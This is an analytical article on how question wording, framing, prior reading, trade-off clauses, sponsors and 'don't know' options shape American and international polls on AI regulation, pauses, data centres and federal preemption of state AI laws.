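The terms did make people think of different things. In another GovAI experiment, each respondent saw one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and selected which of ten applications they thought used it. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. So people can picture quite different machines and be equally keen to have them managed, which may be one reason precautionary majorities appear in polls that define AI differently.

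GovAI also tested the effect of time horizons, which vary between polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact over 10 years, while Pew's questions have used 20. In GovAI's experiment on whether technology would create or destroy jobs, respondents saw a horizon of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. Answers did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the share with no opinion, about a quarter in each.

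Wording can matter more when it changes what a question is about. In spring 2023, the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked a sample of Americans about "sentient" AIs, meaning AIs able to have positive and negative experiences. A few weeks later, it put some of the same statements, without the word "sentient", to another sample recruited in the same way. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 56 percent thought AIs deserved respect and 71 percent thought sentient AIs did. Sixty-one percent thought torturing AIs was wrong, and the share was 16 points higher for sentient AIs. Support for campaigns against the exploitation of AIs was 3 points higher with the word "sentient", which could be chance. AIMS didn't randomise the wording, but the similar recruitment and timing make this close to a randomised comparison, and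 the larger gaps are well beyond sampling error.

The Future of Life Institute survey found a similar pattern, with 7 points more support for holding back superhuman AI than for holding back expert-level AI. The type of AI a question asks about affects answers more than the name the pollster gives it.

The agree/disagree format may also have affected answers in AIMS. Its 2023 supplement, a survey of 1,099 people, found wide support for slowing AI down. In the same survey, 48 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The shares add up to 105 percent, so some people seem to have agreed with both. These views are compatible if humans use AI they control to cause extinction, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is a more likely explanation. It would also inflate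 agreement with statements in favour of slowing AI.

### Giving people something to read first

Other experiments keep the question the same and change what respondents read before it. News coverage or a campaign might influence opinion this way, and pollsters do the same whenever they describe a technology before asking about it.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a randomised wording experiment from the 2018 survey. All respondents read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing further, and the rest each read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second warned that the race could lead to catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then said whether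 the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment, by 27 percent on GovAI's figures, and left agreement with cooperation about the same. This result deserves some caution because it was the only clear effect among six comparisons (three articles and two statements), and the article quoting Hawking contained the same warning of war but had no clear effect. Respondents did not treat the two policies as opposites. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and many people who wanted cooperation with China also wanted more military AI.

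In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to a short text on AI and the environment. The positive text was about saving energy and monitoring the environment, and the negative one was about electricity use and emissions. Each text was attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, and the attribution made almost no difference.

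The texts had a large effect on what people thought AI would do to the environment. On a scale from −100 (a negative effect) to +100 (a positive one), the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Support for regulating AI companies on environmental grounds changed much less. The control group averaged 41.7 on a scale of the same length. The negative text raised this by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2, a drop just short of statistical significance.

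This is the most useful result so far for explaining the gap between the two kinds of poll question, because the same people's estimates of effects and support for rules responded very differently to the same information. A simpler reading is that the texts were about environmental effects rather than regulation, and a text usually changes opinion most on its own subject. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose 15.4 points with the positive text, which was largely about energy use in buildings, while support for regulation fell far less. An article on why AI companies do or don't need supervision might have moved support for regulation just as far.

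The negative text also made readers 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, which it hadn't mentioned, while the positive text had no clear effect on this view (+1.8). A poll that asks about AI's net benefit after a few questions about data centres and electricity bills could therefore get a more negative result than one that asks about it first. Readers of either text also rated themselves 4 to 5 points lower than the control group did on a 100-point scale of how informed they were about AI and the environment, perhaps because the facts showed them how little they knew.

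Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave participants far more to read. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 Americans online, of whom 815 passed a reading test. Most received seven or eight pages of neutral articles on chatbots or on recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and purchases. Half of these packets described the systems in human terms, with phrases such as "think and make the decisions they do". The other half used neutral phrases instead, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

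The human-like language had almost no effect. The study used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another and can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent or small. With the two technologies pooled, the Bayes factor was inconclusive for one outcome and favoured no effect for all the others, including the net-benefit question, which asked whether AI has a positive or negative impact on society.

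A further group of 97 people read three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that reading could change views within one session, partly because earlier work by Palm and colleagues suggested that articles stressing risk could do so. The group's ratings of AI's impact on society fell sharply, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37, but their belief that humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change.

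These last results are less reliable than the factors suggest, because Hou and colleagues compared the group with its own earlier answers and not with people who had read something neutral. The questions on safety testing and loss of control also changed between the two rounds, so if the later questions simply drew gloomier answers, that would look like an effect of the articles. The question on AI's impact on society avoids this problem because it was the same both times. But people who have just read three alarming articles can easily guess what the researchers expect, and some will answer accordingly.

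*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms. A survey that opens by describing superintelligence may therefore increase support for caution on some questions without reducing it on others.

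### Which moves answers more

The table gives the gap between the two most opposed versions in each experiment. The experiments used different scales, but dividing each gap by the length of its scale makes the gaps roughly comparable. The table leaves out YouGov, whose results are percentages of people, and Hou and colleagues, who report the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the shift.

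| Experiment | What differed | Answer measured | Gap, as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | "AI" or "robots" in the statement | Technology needs careful management | 2% |
| Bingaman and colleagues, 2020 | One hopeful or frightening sentence | Support for AI | 5% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2025 | Positive or negative text on the environment | AI's effect on the environment | 25% |
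| Brodeur and colleagues, 2025 | Same texts | AI's effect on humanity | 6% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2025 | Same texts | Regulating AI companies | 5% |

Reading a text beforehand changes answers more than small changes to the question do, but nearly all of the extra effect is on beliefs about the text's subject. A whole text changed views on regulation about as much as a single sentence had changed general support for AI five years earlier. If this holds more widely, net-benefit results will depend a good deal on what respondents have recently read about AI's effects, and precautionary results will depend on it less. That would help explain why the precautionary majority has stayed steady over the years while the net-benefit balance has swung. The evidence is one experiment on one subject, plus a YouGov result suggesting that a reminder of the benefits barely reduces support for a pause.

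### Regulations with a random purpose

Unlike these experiments, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made people choose between safety and progress. It used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare invented options whose features the researchers vary at random. The survey, run in December 2025, covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

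Each proposal's features were assigned at random, so a preference for proposals with a given purpose must come from the purpose. Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. People who thought AI was risky preferred safety proposals more strongly than people who didn't.

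The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety over innovation, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice couldn't reveal which purpose people preferred. In the other 57 percent, the gap must have been about 21 points (12/0.57), so safety beat innovation by roughly 60 to 40. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the four-to-one majority for a pause in the Verasight poll. The difference is partly because these proposals set caution against another valued goal, and everyone had first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Inattention also contributed, since people who choose carelessly pull any result towards 50–50. Only 61 percent of respondents passed a rather strict attention check, although excluding the rest made the preferences only slightly stronger.

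The proposal listed first won 56 percent of the time, whatever was in it, which shows that some people chose without much care. This doesn't distort the comparison between safety and innovation, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. It would distort an ordinary poll that always lists the cautious option first.

Even so, the study didn't randomise respondents between precautionary and net-benefit questions. It asked every respondent which of two regulations they preferred, and no proposal involved waiting for proof of safety or weighed AI's benefits against its harms. The question also presupposed some regulation. Respondents rated even the innovation proposals above the midpoint of the scale on average, so preferring safety to innovation here means preferring one kind of rule to another, not wanting to hold AI back.

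### The experiment still to run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a precautionary or a net-benefit question about AI. Pew splits its panel at random into two halves, called forms, but in its AI surveys it has used them to shorten the lists of items each person sees. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2024), one half judged AI's likely effect on medical care and elections, and the other half its effect on the arts and personal relationships. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), one half said whether they used the chatbot Claude and the other whether they used Gemini. The 2024 survey did include questions close to both kinds, but it asked everyone both whether AI is more likely to harm or benefit them and whether the government will go too far or not far enough in regulating it.

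Other researchers test framings to find out which messages or policies do well. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers interviews, discussion groups and survey experiments with 8,255 people, all meant to find effective ways to talk about the subject. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) mentions several questions that likely voters were asked in more than one framing, to measure support for particular regulations against their strongest objections.

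A suitable experiment would vary only the type of question. Both versions would ask about the same thing, say "AI systems more powerful than today's", and offer two positions and "not sure". The precautionary version could ask whether companies should be free to release such systems now or should wait until independent tests have found them safe. The net-benefit version could ask whether the systems will do more good than harm or more harm than good. Half the sample, chosen at random, would get the precautionary question first.

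Comparing the two groups' first answers would measure the gap between question types with the same date, sample and subject. That gap alone wouldn't show that wording had swayed anyone, since the cautious answer and the optimistic one are compatible. The next question should therefore be the same for everyone, such as whether they support a particular bill. If people who had just thought about safety tests backed the bill more often than those who had just weighed good against harm, the type of question would have changed policy views.

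Each half would then answer the question it hadn't yet seen. This would show how many people expect more good than harm and still want companies to wait, a number for which existing polls give only a minimum. It would also show whether the answers to each question depend on which one comes first.

Detecting a 5-point difference in support for the bill four times out of five would take about 1,600 people in each half, or 3,200 in all. Testing whether the effect differs between chatbots and superhuman AI would mean splitting the sample again and comparing the two differences. Detecting a 5-point gap between them would take four times as many people, nearly 13,000. That is large for an academic survey, but YouGov questioned more people than that about the pause in a single day.

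## Questions that name a cost or an alternative

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is a poll that repeats a question about one restriction, each time offering respondents a different alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that favours binding safety rules for AI, ran such a poll of 1,007 likely voters. Its published topline describes three policies. "No regulation" would put no requirements on AI systems and hold users responsible for anything illegal. "Regulatory guardrails" would make companies build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. A "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proves they would be safe.

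The ban is a precautionary question turned into a law. AIPI offered the policies in pairs:

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails | 13% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation | 14% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, although AIPI described the ban in almost the same words both times. The order of the options can't explain the fall, because AIPI listed the ban second when it won and first when it lost, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment the option listed first had the advantage.

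AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the poll, mentions split-sample experiments among its methods, but the topline shows no evidence of them. The topline gives a reduced number of respondents for only two items, on the 2024 vote and on party leaning, so all 1,007 people apparently answered every version of the policy questions. Earlier answers may have influenced later ones, though an effect as large as 42 points is very unlikely.

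Because the same people answered both questions, we can calculate the minimum share who changed sides. At least 42 percent of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. At most 13 percent can have switched to "not sure", so at least 29 percent preferred the ban to no regulation and guardrails to the ban.

Suppose the policies lie on a line from loosest to strictest, and people like a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The 8 percent who chose no regulation over guardrails must then like no regulation best, and the 21 percent who chose the ban over guardrails must like the ban best. Most of the rest want guardrails. When guardrails aren't on offer, 42 percent of the sample, all from this middle group, choose the ban and only 9 percent choose no regulation, so people in the middle prefer a ban to no rules by more than four to one. This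 fits the AI Policy Institute's view that the 63 percent is "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

However, the description of the guardrails may have helped them win. AIPI told respondents that the guardrails would address extreme risks, including by preventing AI from evading human control. Respondents who believed this could expect the safety of a ban without the delay. Much of the disagreement between people who want standards and people who want a halt is over whether developers know how to build such guardrails, and AIPI itself calls human control of AI an unsolved problem in its summary of the case for regulation. AIPI's descriptions also left out the drawbacks of all three policies, such as slower innovation under the ban.

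In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. AIPI offered no alternative to that statement, only "disagree" and "not sure". Smarter-than-human AI is a narrower subject than any system more powerful than today's, which explains some of the gap between this 82 percent and the 21 percent who chose a ban. But at least 48 percent of the sample both agreed with the statement and chose guardrails over a ban. They may see no conflict if they think companies would demonstrate control through guardrails. Still, advocates who cite the 82 percent as support for a moratorium are counting many people who rejected one a few questions later.

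### Local data centres

AIPI repeated the test with data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57 percent wanted no new ones in their community and 21 percent would allow them. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, 38 percent wanted none and 47 percent would allow them. Both questions worded the ban identically, but support for it was 19 points lower among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents in the second, so the effect of the alternative varied little by party.

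The data-centre ban kept more of its support than the ban on more powerful AI, which lost two-thirds. One likely reason is that the guardrails cover safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not the electricity bills, water use or noise that bother a data centre's neighbours. AIPI offered the guardrails as a package, so the results don't show whether the safety rules or the retraining won people over.

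The AI Policy Institute press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* describes the result as majority support for regulated data centres. Support was 47 percent, which is a majority only if the 15 percent who were not sure are excluded.

### Oversight in eight framings

The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight framings. Five were forced choices. The other three asked whether respondents supported or opposed a single proposal and included an argument from each side.

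| Oversight policy | Set against | Drawback of oversight mentioned | For oversight | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Opposing it | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | Less help for American companies to move fast | 69% | 19% |
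| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | Opposing it | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | Companies know the technology best | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for security risks | Opposing it | Too much government influence, slower development | 59% | 23% |

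Naming a drawback seems to have made little difference. The two framings without one produced 78 and 65 percent, and those with one produced between 59 and 71. The margin depended more on how mild the alternative was. Guardrails beat no regulation by 70 points, while required review beat voluntary review by 43 and government-led standards beat company-led ones by 38. Few people defend having no rules at all, so a question that offers no rules as the only alternative will nearly always produce a lopsided result. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* describes other polls of competitive states and districts, in which guardrails beat no regulation by 81 percent to 6 and by 81 to 8.

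The eight framings do not all describe the same policy, so the 19-point range can't be read as the effect of wording. A law requiring companies to run safety tests differs from having government experts test for cyberattack and bioweapon risks, and either might be more popular for reasons unrelated to the wording. The AI Policy Institute fairly says on its website that the size of the majority depends on the question, and its claim that oversight wins by at least five to two in every framing is also correct.

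### Trade-off clauses

Some pollsters mention a downside of caution in the question, with a clause such as "even if it slows innovation". Without such a clause, respondents may assume that delay has no downside. If support for caution depends on that assumption, adding the clause should sharply reduce support.

Support for AI rules stayed high when a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in technology, mentioned slower development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep its rules on safe AI and secure data "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine percent wanted development as fast as possible even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* gives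 a lower figure from March 2025, with 62 percent of voters wanting strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if they slowed innovation, and 20 percent wanting fewer rules even if that increased the risk.

Gallup and Change Research each attached a cost to both sides, which is fairer than Quinnipiac's September 2026 question, where only the safety standards had a drawback and 86 percent supported them. The 18-point difference between Gallup and Change Research may come from the verbs and adjectives. Gallup offered a choice between *maintaining* rules and reducing them, so anyone wary of change had a reason to choose the first. Change Research asked about *strict* rules, which sound new. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and many respondents probably couldn't have named one.

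Fox News polls have used a looser kind of trade-off, asking voters to choose between two goals. In its December 2025 poll, 8 in 10 voters chose careful development over rapid advancement. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar result from May, when 80 percent prioritized protecting the public interest and 19 percent prioritized promoting innovation. "Careful" and "protecting the public" are hard to oppose, and neither question made clear what voters would lose by choosing them.

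The agreement also ended when Fox News asked about means instead of goals. In December, Balara found, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, and about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. In May, voters split 51 to 49 over whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act alone. An 80 percent majority for caution can include people who would disagree about any particular law.

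A more basic limit of trade-off clauses is that they name a cost without giving its size. "More slowly" could mean six months or ten years, and in the worked example the choice to wait or go ahead depended on the size of the loss. The polls therefore show that most Americans would accept *some* loss of speed for safety. To find out how much, a pollster would have to ask random groups about different delays and see at what length support drops, and none of these polls did so.

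### The argument from China

Opponents of regulation most often warn that the United States might fall behind China. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent of Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, so at least 59 percent of the sample held that view and also wanted to keep safety rules even if AI development slowed.

Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a more direct test. In April 2026 Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters, and a majority chose stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding America's lead to China. A year earlier, the company had also found a majority for stricter domestic rules even if American companies became less competitive. The word "potentially" makes the newer trade-off easier to accept, because the rules are certain but losing the lead is only possible.

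The China argument had its largest measured effect in a poll for the conservative group America's New Majority Project, described in its *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). In May 2024 the pollsters asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. Respondents preferred limits by 66 percent to 19. The pollsters then told them that slowing down could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent said Chinese leadership and 36 percent said rapid development at home. Asked next about an agreement limiting AI, 74 percent said they had no trust in the party to keep to it. The pollsters then repeated the original question.

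This time 33 percent wanted speed, up 14 points, and 50 percent wanted limits, down 16 points. The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. The group says in its summary that 14 percent of Americans changed their opinion in favour of rapid development, but 14 points is the net change. More people could have moved that way, because anyone switching in the other direction would offset some of them.

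The shift came almost entirely from older voters. After two questions about China, support for fast development rose from 14 to 30 percent among baby boomers and older generations and from 16 to 36 percent in Generation X, but only from 34 to 35 percent in Generation Z. The youngest voters had been by far the most supportive, but the questions left the generations nearly level. Each group is far smaller than the full sample, but a 20-point rise is too large to be noise.

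It is harder to tell how much of the 14-point change the argument caused. No control group answered the same question twice with something neutral in between. The repeated question began with the word "Now", which invites people to reconsider, and by then they could easily guess what the pollsters hoped to hear. Respondents also heard no reply from supporters of limits, as they would in a real debate, so the 14 points probably overstate the argument's effect outside a survey. In its advice on using the data, America's New Majority Project says that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions but that rapid development remains a minority position, which is a fair summary of its results.

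Weeks later, a poll from the opposite camp covered the same rivalry. TIME reported on AI Policy Institute polling from June 2024 in which three-quarters of voters in each party preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country to have extremely powerful AI. Here too the wording contributed to the result, since "careful" and "controlled" are both favorable words.

Worry about China doesn't always reduce support for restrictions. In AIPI's 2026 poll, 71 percent prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent prioritized letting developers innovate freely. Export controls on AI software and hardware had 64 percent support. The argument about China weakened support most when the proposal was to cooperate with other countries. After reading that adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions,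 55 percent supported shared international safety standards and 26 percent opposed them, the narrowest margin for any of the poll's safety proposals. Among Republicans, 49 percent supported the standards and 33 percent opposed them.

People can also find an argument against a policy convincing and still support the policy. The University of Maryland (2025) found Americans receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties favoured all five regulatory proposals it tested.

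### State laws and federal preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected that provision by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, Republican leaders considered attaching a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Groups on both sides commissioned polls, and each side's polls found a majority for its position.

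TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, hired the polling firm Morning Consult to run its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption, worked with YouGov and published its November findings in *Poll*. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that also opposes preemption, reported its survey from the same month in *National AI Toplines* (2025). The table also includes two later polls. In the table, "for" means in favour of federal rules only.

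| Poll | Choice offered | For | Against | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% | 29% | None offered |
| TechNet, end of same survey | Same | 76% | 24% | None offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, Nov 2025 | Adding a provision to "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating" AI | 19% | 57% | 24% unsure |
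| Demand Progress, Nov 2025 | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% not sure |
| Demand Progress, same survey | One national standard, or a federal minimum that states can add to | 34% | 53% | 13% not sure |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | 31% | 40% | 30% not sure |
| AIPI, June 2026 | States barred, states free, or states free until Congress legislates | 16% | 20% | 50% until Congress legislates, 14% not sure |

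TechNet's question omits the blocking of state laws. It describes a national policy as if one were ready to replace those laws, though Congress had passed no such policy. "Development policy" is also vague, since it could equally mean promoting AI or regulating it. The alternative, fifty states each *mandating* something, sounds chaotic, and respondents could not choose a national standard that left room for state rules.

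Many of them seem to have wanted that. Later in the survey, 70 percent agreed that national standards would be crucial and could still let states address their own residents' concerns. At least 46 percent of the sample must have both agreed with this and chosen the single national policy at the end, so not everyone who chose that policy was voting to exclude the states.

TechNet's poll asked about the national policy twice, with nine items about state AI laws in between. In those items, respondents learned of more than 1,000 state bills and considered whether a fragmented system would hold the country back against China and whether small companies would suffer. One item included a sentence presenting the opposing side. Support for the national policy rose by 5 points, or 88 people out of 2,065. The China questions in the New Majority poll produced a much larger rise, but support in TechNet's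 poll started at 71 percent, and TechNet had already asked people, just before the first version, to agree that a single standard would help America lead the world.

The Institute for Family Studies question leaves out a different half of the policy, the federal replacement, and gives no reason why someone might want one. It does mention a military spending bill, and a respondent might object to slipping an unrelated measure into it. That doesn't seem to be the main reason for the 57 percent, since the margin was also three to one on the institute's earlier question, which was simply about legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years" (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*).

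YouGov's own question in spring 2026 also used the word "blocking," but opposition led by only 9 points. YouGov asked adult citizens, while the Institute for Family Studies asked voters, and YouGov's question did not specify a ten-year term or mention a bill. Thirty percent of YouGov's respondents were not sure, which suggests that many Americans had never considered whether states or Congress should regulate AI.

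Demand Progress did offer a federal standard as part of the choice, and it made little difference. A national standard that states couldn't add to got 34 percent support, about the same as barring states outright. When the question said the standard would include transparency requirements for large AI companies, 31 percent would block the states and 56 percent would not. These items came after several about the party fight over the defence bill, and the number of respondents had fallen from 2,257 to about 1,500 by then. But the question asked before the partisan items gave nearly the same result, so the order probably didn't matter much.

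In TechNet's poll, 71 percent of people preferred a single national policy to fifty separate policies. Demand Progress's poll offered a similar national option, a single national standard, but the alternative was a federal floor that states could add to. In that poll, 34 percent chose the national standard and most people preferred the floor.

AIPI's middle option is ambiguous in another way. Half of its respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a law. AIPI adds them to the 20 percent who would leave states free, and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as accurately add them to the 16 percent who would bar states now, and report that 66 percent want federal rules to take over eventually. AIPI's wording doesn't say what the federal law would contain or whether states could add to it, and some respondents might accept a strong federal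 law in place of state rules but not a weak one.

In a poll by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the firm Echelon Insights, 59 percent opposed putting the ten-year provision in the budget bill, but 81 percent agreed with a statement that ended "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws*, 2025). The extra 22 points came from wording the statement as a slogan with no counterargument. The most informative figure is the 73 percent who wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. A member of Congress would misread the public by taking TechNet's 71 percent as a mandate to block state laws, or the Institute for Family Studies' 57 percent as opposition to a national standard.

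### Sponsors and the Blue Rose dispute

A sponsor can get favorable results by choosing the questions, without tampering with the numbers. Morning Consult, which polled for TechNet, also polled 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 for the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69 percent agreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63 percent agreed that it will expose young people to harmful content online. TechNet had asked respondents about seven statements that supported its own case, and between 62 and 70 percent agreed with each. The two sponsors had opposite aims but used the same agree/disagree format and got about the same level of agreement. Acquiescence would produce this pattern, though respondents may have believed all the statements.

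Published findings that don't suit their sponsor deserve extra weight. America's New Majority Project put its finding that 66 percent favoured limits at the top of its report, although it was worried about laws restricting AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to keep America ahead, co-sponsored the Gallup survey that found 80 percent willing to go slower. Respondents can also see bias where a sponsor has tried to avoid it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that several people complained that its survey favoured the AI industry, though the institute opposes preemption and says it worded every question as neutrally as it could.

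The most detailed dispute over a sponsor's questions concerns *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for the Democratic Party. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, attacked the deck in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). Blue Rose does not appear to have published a reply, but readers can check the main charges against the slides.

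ITIF objects most to a question about whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or giving companies incentives to innovate, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Respondents preferred the first option by 58 percent to 20. ITIF is right that the drawbacks are lopsided, since one affects corporate profits and the other people's livelihoods, and that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies. But when ITIF quotes the second option, it omits "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world in developing AI", which was the best reason respondents were given to choose it. The omission makes the question look more one-sided than it was.

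ITIF also says that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views on AI. The slides don't support this. The "rigged" item was a forced choice against the view that things in America are mostly fair, and it came from a December 2025 survey, while the AI questions came from separate surveys in January and March 2026. The language of a rigged system frames the whole deck, but that affects the deck's readers, not the respondents, who had already answered.

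ITIF has a stronger case on the advertising. The last results slide includes a sample script claiming, without a source, that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. It also ranks videos by how much they increase support for Democrats. This is a test of persuasion and shouldn't be quoted as a measure of opinion. The slide doesn't make the earlier percentages wrong, but it gives some indication of why Blue Rose chose those questions.

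Finally, ITIF accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result behind the 69 percent who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. In that balanced result, 44 percent of Americans are optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent are pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans aren't wholly against AI. ITIF treats the 44 percent as the true state of opinion but leaves out another result from that slide. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", 18 percent were optimistic, 39 percent pessimistic and 29 percent not sure.

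## What a "don't know" option changes

Blue Rose let respondents answer "not sure", and TechNet did not. Without that option, some people who have no view pick a side and are counted as supporters or opponents. The effect on the result depends on how many such people there are and which side they pick.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

George Bishop, a survey researcher at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether Congress should repeal "the 1975 public affairs act", which never existed. About a third took a side, according to Psych Web's *Other Problems with Polls*. Smith's 1981 review, *Nonattitudes*, reports that when Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but obscure bills, 26 to 31 percent gave an opinion.

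Both teams then tried a filter, which asks whether respondents have an opinion before asking what it is. Sturgis and Smith (2010) report in *Fictitious issues revisited* that the share giving an opinion fell from about a third to about one in ten. In Schuman and Presser's experiments on real subjects, explicitly offering "don't know" usually raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. The 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and 4.7 percent answered "don't know" when the question didn't mention that option, compared with 22.4 percent when it did.

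Answers about obscure and invented laws suggest that people with no prior opinion guess what a question means, rather than picking an answer more or less at random, as the political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s. Schuman and Presser asked about the obscure Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. According to Smith, many respondents seem to have supported it because they wanted to curb inflation and the bill sounded like a way to do so. Sturgis and Smith repeated the test in Britain with an invented Monetary Control Bill and also concluded that respondents look for a likely meaning and then answer in their own terms. People who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the bill, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to.

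Random answers pull a poll's result towards an even split, while answers that people infer from the wording push it towards whatever the wording suggests, which could be far from 50–50.

### The 2024 experiment

Despite these findings, many pollsters leave the option out. They mainly cite a 2002 study by the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues, which used telephone and face-to-face surveys from around 1990. It found that a "don't know" option encourages satisficing, meaning that people who have an opinion choose the easy answer to avoid the effort of expressing it. On this view, the option shrinks the sample without improving the answers or changing the balance between support and opposition.

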